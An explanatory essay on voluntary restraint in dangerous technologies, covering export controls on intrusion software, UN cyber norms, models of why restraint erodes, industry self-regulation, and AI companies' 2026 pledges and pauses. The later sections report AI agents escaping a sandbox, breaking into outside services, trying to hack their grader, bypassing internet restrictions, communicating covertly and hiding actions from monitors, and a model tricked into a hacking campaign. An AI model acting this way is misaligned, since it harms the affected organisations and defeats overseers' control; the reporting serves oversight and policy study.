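The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries, including the United States and Russia, to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. It isn't a treaty, and each member writes and enforces its own rules. In December 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software". They were responding to companies such as Hacking Team in Italy and the makers of FinFisher in Germany and Britain, whose spyware had turned up on the computers of journalists and dissidents.

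Under the definition, intrusion software must evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, and then either take or change data or make a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because a person carrying an infected phone across a border might then have needed a licence.

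The European Union applied the new controls from the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a stricter version. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the department would normally have refused licences for products with zero-day capabilities. The proposal drew almost 300 comments, many from alarmed security researchers. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. American export law also treats sharing information with a foreign colleague as an export, even within the same office, so an international team might have needed permission to discuss a flaw. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

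The definition covered researchers, who were not its intended targets, because it described what code does. The proof of concept a researcher sends to a browser's maker defeats the browser's protections and makes it run instructions it should reject. Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their networks with the same methods a criminal would use. The owner has agreed to this, but nobody can tell that from the code. The control on technical knowledge made the problem worse because it also covered the explanations researchers send with their proofs of concept.

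The United States never adopted the 2015 draft and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had built Microsoft's first programme for paying people who report flaws, joined its delegation as a technical expert. In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge shared to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the software controls from everything that operates or communicates with intrusion software to systems that create, deliver, or command and control it.

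The Commerce Department issued its own rule in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement, which took effect the following March. Exporters can now send most of these products to most countries without a licence. They generally need one for government customers in countries such as China and Russia, and for any customer they have reason to think will break into systems without the owner's permission. This rule comes much closer to separating attackers from defenders, but it depends on what exporters know about their customers, who can lie.

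AI developers have the same difficulty with their users. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign that it blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had got the company's Claude model to carry out most of the campaign by presenting the task as legitimate security testing (Csernatoni and Pawlak, *When AI Agents Attack*, 2026).

### What happened to the spyware companies

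Export controls gave authorities in some countries real power over spyware companies. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, after leaked emails exposed its customers, and the company then needed separate permission for each sale outside the European Union. In Germany, campaigners filed a complaint in 2019 alleging that FinFisher had sold spyware to Turkey without a licence. Police raided the company's offices the next year, it became insolvent in 2022, and prosecutors charged four former managers in 2023. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case without the export rule.

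A licensing system restrains a company only if the government that issues the licences wants it to. Israel isn't a member of Wassenaar but follows its lists. Its defence ministry still licensed exports of Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, to governments that used it against journalists and political opponents. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, which did more visible harm to its business than the licensing had.

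The overall market kept growing. In 2025 spyware vendors topped Google's list of groups exploiting zero-days, ahead of states such as China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a 'zero-day.' The spyware industry is watching*. Twelve years of export controls may have kept some worse products off the market, but they had not made the industry small. The Atlantic Council expects AI to further weaken the pressure on vendors. If spyware costs less to develop, vendors need fewer sales to break even, so sanctions are less likely to put them out of business, and more governments may be able to build their own.

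Wassenaar is also too slow to keep up with AI, because every member must agree to change its lists, and Russia is a member. In June 2026, the United States used its own export law to restrict an Anthropic model, and Anthropic disabled the model worldwide. The government reversed its decision 18 days later, according to AEI.

Britain and France have also tried to influence how governments buy and use commercial hacking tools. In February 2024 they launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks with other governments, companies and campaigners. The talks produced a voluntary code of practice for states in April 2025, with 21 countries as its first supporters. These countries promised to use hacking tools lawfully and only where needed, to supervise the agencies that use them, and to avoid vendors whose products are abused. The supporters included Greece and Poland, where earlier scandals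 had exposed the use of spyware on journalists or politicians. Israel, where several leading vendors are based, was not among them. The code sets no penalty for breaking it, and since governments usually buy spyware in secret, outsiders will have trouble telling whether they follow the code.

### The eleven UN norms

In July 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for what states should do with computer networks in peacetime. The UN General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by them that December. Three of the norms tell states what to avoid:

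- knowingly letting people use their territory for wrongful attacks on other countries;
- deliberately damaging another country's critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies;
- attacking another country's computer emergency teams, or using their own teams to attack.

Under the other eight, states should cooperate on security, look at all the evidence before blaming anyone, help one another against crime and terrorism, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help, keep supply chains trustworthy while limiting the spread of malicious tools, and encourage the reporting of flaws. The last two largely overlap with Wassenaar and the American board, but a state can encourage researchers to report flaws while its spies keep the ones they find secret.

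The norms do not mention spying. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* describes it as a grey area unless it crosses a threshold such as interfering with critical infrastructure. A state can therefore break into a foreign power company, look around and stay there for years while still claiming to respect the norms, and it may not openly break one until it shuts off the power.

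Within five months, on 23 December 2015, hackers switched off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. The United States and the European Union later attributed the attack to a unit of Russian military intelligence, which Russia denies. The EU imposed sanctions on the unit in July 2020, and the United States charged six of its officers that October, nearly five years after the blackout. By then, the unit had also cut off part of Kyiv's power in December 2016 and released NotPetya. None of the officers has stood trial, and the unit attacked Ukraine's grid again after the full-scale invasion of 2022.

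Only the Security Council could order a response that binds every country, and Russia can veto its decisions. The norms gave other governments an agreed standard to accuse Russia of breaking, which may have made it easier for EU members to agree on sanctions. But nothing in the record suggests that the accusation or the sanctions changed what the unit did.

Governments have since reaffirmed the norms several times, and in 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism. In their final report, the negotiators acknowledged that AI had made malicious hacking easier. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the European Union and several developing countries wanted to give AI threats priority, while the United States and Israel opposed going into detail because they considered it outside the group's mandate. The new forum works by consensus,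 so any country can block a stricter rule on AI-run attacks.

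## Why does voluntary restraint erode?

Voluntary restraint erodes when someone gains more by breaking it than they lose once others respond. That becomes more likely as temptation grows, as breaches take longer to detect, and as more actors become able to break it. Restraint can also fail when everyone means well, because one person who misjudges the danger can break it. Most of this reasoning comes from mathematical models, though evidence from two American industries suggests that outside enforcement matters too.

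### When does breaking a promise pay?

Two hypothetical laboratories have agreed not to build a certain hacking tool. Each year, a laboratory gets a payoff of R if both hold back, P if both build the tool, and T if it alone builds it. T is larger than R because the tool is most useful to a laboratory whose rival lacks it. R is larger than P because a race leaves both worse off. The worst outcome for a laboratory is to be the only one without the tool. If they faced the choice only once, both would build it, because each would do better by building it whatever its rival did.

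But the laboratories face this choice every year, so one that is thinking of breaking the agreement has to consider what its rival will do later. Suppose the rival discovers the breach after k years and builds the tool too from then on. Let d be the weight a laboratory puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 now if it comes next year and 8.1 if it comes in two years.

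- Holding back for ever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d).
- Breaking the agreement is worth T for k years and P in every later year, which adds up to [T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ]/(1 − d).

Restraint holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what the cheat gains each year before discovery, and the bottom is what it loses each year once its rival responds. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 0.5. The laboratories then need a d of at least 0.50 if a breach is discovered after one year, 0.71 if discovery takes two years and 0.84 if it takes four. A laboratory with a d of 0.8 would honour the agreement if breaches were discovered within three years, but not if discovery took four.

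The payoffs can change while an agreement is in force. If a technical advance raised T from 5 to 9, the d needed to sustain restraint with a two-year delay would rise from 0.71 to 0.87. Something like this happened in 1961, when the Berlin crisis made nuclear testing more valuable to the Soviet Union. Fear of a race lowers the d needed. If P fell from 1 to −3, with T back at 5 and the same delay, the d needed would fall from 0.71 to 0.50.

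Doubts about an agreement's future also weaken it and can help to cause its collapse, because they make laboratories more likely to cheat. A laboratory that cared about next year as much as this one, but saw a 30 per cent chance each year that the agreement would collapse anyway, would behave as if its d were 0.7. It would then cheat if cheating took two years to discover.

Nobody can measure T, R and P for a real dispute, so these numbers show only the direction of each change's effect. The condition is also optimistic because it assumes that the rival responds as soon as it discovers the breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on other countries' violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, k should count the years until someone responds. The European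 Union, for example, took more than four years to impose sanctions on the Russian unit that cut off Ukraine's electricity in 2015.

### The more actors, the likelier a breach

Suppose each of n actors has a probability p of breaking a restraint in any one year, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them keep to it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 per cent, the chance of a breach each year is 14 per cent with three actors and 64 per cent with 20. For 20 actors to be as safe as three, each one's yearly probability of breaking the restraint would have to be below 0.8 per cent.

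Extra years raise the risk of a breach, just as extra actors do. Three actors over five years give 15 chances of a breach, which raises the probability of at least one to 54 per cent. A restraint that looks solid in its first year can therefore still be more likely than not to fail within five.

The 64 per cent yearly chance of a breach assumes that the 20 actors decide independently. This is rarely true, and other assumptions can give very different figures. The same breakthrough may tempt every actor at once. If all 20 always moved together, the yearly chance of a breach would be only 5 per cent, but the restraint would then collapse completely. Alternatively, each actor might be most tempted when the others hold back, because an actor gains most by breaking the restraint alone. If, as a result, no two ever broke it in the same year, the chance of a breach could in theory reach 100 per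 cent.

How much a single breach matters depends on the activity. Most scientists kept to the 2015 statement on gene-edited babies after He Jiankui ignored it, whereas one person can end a secret by publishing it.

### Breaches by people who mean well

The laboratories in the first model cheat because they expect to gain. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that restraint can fail even if everyone wants only what is best for the world. In its model, each actor estimates the value of some action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The decision therefore depends on the most optimistic actor, even if the average estimate is about right.

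Suppose a harmful action has a true value of −1, and actors' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake rises to about 50 per cent with four actors and 97 per cent with 20. One of the paper's examples is the magazine that printed the principle of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, although Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether that did more harm than good.

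Threats of retaliation may not deter people who believe they are acting for everyone's benefit. Bostrom and colleagues suggest other remedies. The actors can share their evidence, although they may disagree about whether to share it. They can also require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it, because an actor who favours an action that everyone else has rejected has probably overestimated its value. In one version of the model, where both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is an estimate of 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, instead of zero. Or the actors can let the group decide, for instance by a vote, even if they still disagree. The biologists of 1974 did something similar when they held back until they could decide together at Asilomar.

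The obvious objection is that progress often depends on people who defy their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history may not favour their principle, but point out that people may mainly remember the dissenters who turned out to be right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats the concession as a serious weakness in their case. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues more narrowly that the curse doesn't affect all decision-makers, since rational ones can allow for it. That is true in the model, but a scientist with a discovery to publish rarely knows how many others have made it or what they decided. Even if dissenters have a good record on average, a single mistake could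 be disastrous and impossible to undo.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to replace a voluntary restraint with a binding one, because a single objector can block any agreement that needs everyone's consent. If each of the 44 countries that must ratify the nuclear test ban treaty independently had a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all would ratify would be only about 10 per cent.

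### Inspections that reveal too much

Faster detection makes cheating less attractive, so governments could in principle rescue many agreements by allowing inspections. In the formula above, as k shrinks towards zero, dᵏ rises towards 1, which is always enough to deter cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model, in which one state may arm secretly while another watches it. If inspections revealed only whether the first state was arming, the two could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. Cheating would bring no advantage, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

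Real inspectors see more than that. Someone checking a military base for banned missiles also learns where its defences are weak, and the inspector's side might exploit that knowledge rather than keep the agreement. A deal therefore has to be open enough to expose cheating without endangering the inspected state, which is sometimes impossible.

Coe and Vaynman test this against three sets of negotiations, using records of what officials believed at the time. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count from outside. During the Cold War, most deals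 also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help. These cases fit the theory well, but records of what officials feared can't show that they would have reached a deal if they had feared less.

Voluntary restraint is harder to sustain when a technology's military and civilian uses closely resemble each other. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The Americans refused, and the two sides never agreed on inspections.

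The second problem is that inspectors may learn other secrets kept nearby. Nuclear plants have the first problem, since the same machines can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, but an inspector there learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft. That helps explain why so many governments admit nuclear inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman expect hacking tools to be harder to limit than warships of similar military value, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a cargo vessel, while a security tester and a spy may use identical code. An inspector searching an intelligence agency's computers for exploits would also come across many other secrets. Anyone who read the exploits could use them or have the underlying flaws fixed, so an inspection could ruin the exploits that the agreement allowed the agency to keep.

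Without inspections, countries can break an agreement in secret. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while the treaty was in force, until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposal for checking compliance, partly to protect companies' commercial secrets.

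Nuclear inspectors have missed violations too. An Iranian opposition group, not the International Atomic Energy Agency, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. But the agency could then visit the sites and establish that Iran had broken its obligations, which nobody could do for the Soviet biological programme. Inspections don't help much when a party openly leaves an agreement. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while the agency was still reporting that Iran was complying.

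### Two industries that policed themselves

American chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's trade association required every member to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a company for falling short.

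*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which between 130 and 160 were members of the programme at any one time. The study weighted each chemical by its toxicity, compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry, and measured how quickly each company improved.

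Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than expected, were large, or had names or brands that business students recognised. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster. Some of their tests compared each company only with itself over time, to allow for lasting differences between members and non-members.

The study measured only routine emissions, but the programme also aimed to prevent accidents, which are too rare to compare in this way. Members might also have taught good practice to non-members, which would hide a real benefit. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), Lenox said the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but he gave most of the credit to public pressure and more efficient production.

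*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways industry self-regulation can fail. Bad performers join to improve their image, members neglect duties that nobody checks, and companies outside the scheme benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King's later summary, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), lists third-party checks and the threat of government regulation among the features of schemes that work.

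The nuclear power industry did much better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant and report in confidence. According to a presentation published by CSIS, the institute can take a poor report to a company's board and press for new managers or even a shutdown, and its ratings affect the company's insurance premiums. Some members resisted during the first five years, and the industry gave the institute more authority in response.

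In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) credits this self-regulation with much of the industry's improvement in safety. The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all the companies. The companies also answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which, as the Government Accountability Office explains, licenses and inspects plants and can fine their owners. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its own findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

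Shared fate alone can't explain the difference, because the chemical companies had also shared the damage from Bhopal. Inspections and a regulator look like the more important advantages. But the evidence on nuclear power is weaker than that on chemicals. Every American nuclear operator belonged to the institute, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and nobody can separate the institute's effect from the regulator's.

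The nuclear model may also be hard to copy. Slides by James Ellis, a retired American admiral who once ran the institute, list several unusual features of the industry: a single accident transformed it, its companies were regional and competed less than most, and they used nearly identical technology with no trade secrets to protect. AI companies compete worldwide and guard their training methods closely. When a US government commission considered a similar institute for offshore oil drilling, its co-chairman Bill Reilly told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

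### Conditions for lasting restraint

The table separates conditions that researchers have tested against evidence from those that rest mainly on models.

| Condition | Restraint tends to last if | Restraint tends to erode if | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a breach | it is small | it is large or growing | Model; the 1958–61 test moratorium fits |
| Delay before others respond | it is short | it is long, or nobody responds | Model; the Soviet biological programme fits |
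| Number of capable actors | there are few | there are many | Model that assumes independent decisions |
| Who judges the danger | the group decides together | each actor decides alone | Model; the historical record is disputed |
| What inspections reveal | they show little except compliance | they expose other secrets | Model and historical case studies |
| Enforcement | outsiders check and can penalise | members assess themselves | Data on chemical companies; a case study of nuclear power |
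| Shared fate | one member's failure hurts all | members can profit from a rival's failure | Case study of nuclear power; not enough for chemical companies |

### Restraint that the models leave out

People sometimes forgo a tempting technology even when these conditions are poor. Most of the countries that developed uranium centrifuges did not go on to build a bomb. Kemp attributes this to alliances, trade and ideas of responsible behaviour. If countries weighed only military payoffs, we would expect far more nuclear powers than there are.

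Defenders of the models can reply that the payoffs should include such reasons. If a government would lose its allies by building a bomb, its T is lower than its generals think. This is reasonable if someone estimates T beforehand, but adjusting it afterward would let the model fit any outcome. The formula also doesn't explain why a government comes to see a weapon as shameful or unnecessary.

Politics can also change what governments are willing to sign. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) describes her later book, which argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies. The models are therefore more useful for identifying the pressures on a restraint than for predicting when it will break. Habits, alliances and moral beliefs can sustain a restraint for decades, but unlike the ease of detecting a breach,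 they can change with the government.

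## Have AI companies kept their own pauses and pledges?

By their own accounts, AI companies have kept the pauses they set for themselves, but those pauses were short and much of their work continued. Their record on broader promises is worse. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to hold back models they could not make safe enough, and both have since made that promise depend partly on what their rivals do.

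### Early pledges, 2019–24

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable English. It held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By August, though, two graduate students had rebuilt the full-size model with about $50,000 worth of computing power and put it online, which showed that OpenAI could delay the model only until somebody else chose to build it. The copy did little harm because GPT-2 proved much less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

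In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company that July. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter.

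Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or attack networks, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He has an interest in the question, since his company was among those that carried on. The letter had also proposed using the six months to agree on shared safety rules and have outside experts audit them. In late 2026 the companies were still promising to arrange outside checks.

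The White House got more agreement by asking for less. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments there, and nine more companies joined over the next year. Their promises included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-made material. Some promises were easy to keep. In autumn 2023 OpenAI reported that it had met its promise to join a forum on safety standards by founding one with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

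In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring scheme to mark all 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what the companies had made public. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest, 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

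A company that guards its weights well but doesn't describe its defences, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, would also score zero. The study therefore shows that outsiders couldn't tell whether the 11 companies kept their promise to protect their weights, not that the companies broke it. Of the companies' promises, this one matters most for hacking tools, because a developer can't switch off a stolen copy.

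The firmest promise came in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They agreed to publish their rules by the next summit, in February 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, counted 12 companies with published rules that spring. Each company set its own thresholds and could change them later.

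### Two promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's careless release would already have made the world more dangerous, so its own safeguards could prevent less of the harm.

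Those conditions make the clause narrower than some coverage suggested. TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* ("Manipulation and disinformation, removed by OpenAI from the list of critical risks") reported that OpenAI no longer ruled out releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had released a similar one. The earlier rules had barred the release of anything above "medium" risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments through a different change, which dropped a requirement to test versions of a model that had received extra training.

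Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a policy of pausing only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors were racing ahead. That June the company said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026).

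Both companies were describing a real problem. In the two-laboratory model, each laboratory does worst if it alone holds back, and a promise to hold back whatever the other does is hard to believe. But OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Anthropic's, because a rival's release is public and OpenAI has said it would announce its response. Anthropic's lead depends on unreleased models inside several companies, so outsiders can't tell whether its condition for a pause is met. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for that either.

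### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI turned off its agents' usual safeguards for the hacking evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because it expected the agents to stay inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of its computer systems. The agents used a software flaw to get out and broke into four services besides Hugging Face, which Fortune (2026) does not name. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei said that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but warned that a more capable group of agents that behaved the same way could do catastrophic damage.

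OpenAI stopped some work immediately and more after a second incident in September. Much of this work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What carried on | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running its advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet | From just after the July break-in; some work was still on hold on 18 August | Work it had moved to more secure systems | A separate decision on each piece of work |
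| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Products and other research | Better isolation and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and tests | New safety and security requirements |
| All training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Work with less capable models | Repairs, further testing and a ban on internet access during training |

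Anthropic made a similar but less detailed announcement. In July it had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's summer pauses involved substantial engineering work and "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company required automatic monitoring of every training run and evaluation that used tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected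 to pause the activity.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would repeat what happened in July, by giving them very hard hacking tasks with a tempting target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued the target in 56 per cent of the tests. OpenAI says Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests in a simulation modelled on one known incident, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of escape.

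A different kind of escape came less than a month after the largest run restarted. On 20 September an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and did so about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the alert was the most serious kind, that was five times the limit OpenAI had announced in August.

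This time the company paused nearly everything involving its most capable models and abandoned the affected model. It promised not to restart the rest until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tried harder to break its own defences. It tested those defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems.

The results suggest that the summer pause had ended too early. After July, OpenAI had reduced the number of services through which a model in training might reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, they also found ways to pass messages to one another and to break out of the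 software that isolates them from the host computer. OpenAI said none of the routes it found to the internet was trivial to exploit without detection by its monitors.

OpenAI restarted its training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had met both conditions, and it added a third measure by training its most advanced models without internet access. The agents use a stored copy of the web instead of live websites. The ban is to last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that OpenAI did not say what those safeguards would be.

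The ban is stricter than the rules it replaced, but almost everything known about it comes from OpenAI. The company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

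### Attempts to slow down together

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped alone, but many people in the industry wanted a joint slowdown, partly because they doubted that one company could hold back alone for long. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed Pacing the Frontier, a letter in which they complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

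Amodei's September essay turned this into a three-step plan:

- outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check that it kept its promises;
- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei did not want training to stop, and thought spending an extra year or two on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger.

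Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the plan the same day, though they did not all mean the same thing by it. Altman said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

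Critics asked who would gain from the proposed slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Chinese state media noted that Amodei also wanted to widen the American lead over China. China Daily compared the plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A slowdown that preserves the leader's advantage may still reduce the danger, as the halt in nuclear testing perhaps does, but competitors who are behind have less reason to join.

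American competition law was a more immediate obstacle. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the public endorsements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions worth less. Their lawyer also said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements governed its safety, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

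The suit may fail, since four executives praising an idea on the same day is weak evidence that they made a deal. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. But if a court accepted their argument, companies could not legally agree to slow down together, even though such agreements are meant to keep rivals from exploiting a company that slows down alone.

President Trump first rejected a slowdown and called the prospect of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The accord contains four commitments, none of which is to slow down. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, which the White House later said it expected by 31 December. Internal controls and independent compliance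 committees are due by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them.

The ten Dumfries House Principles, launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, require even less. King Charles convened the companies in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran the talks that followed. The principles call "prudence at the frontier" common sense, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). They also state that red lines on AI attacks on critical systems should require international agreement. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains that they don't aim to prescribe regulation. They include no enforcement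 or duty to report. It is unclear whether any company signed them. LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, while Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped draft the text but none formally signed it.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued at the September meeting that safety was each company's responsibility and not a matter for a coordinated pause. Days later he told an interviewer that if labs couldn't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down".

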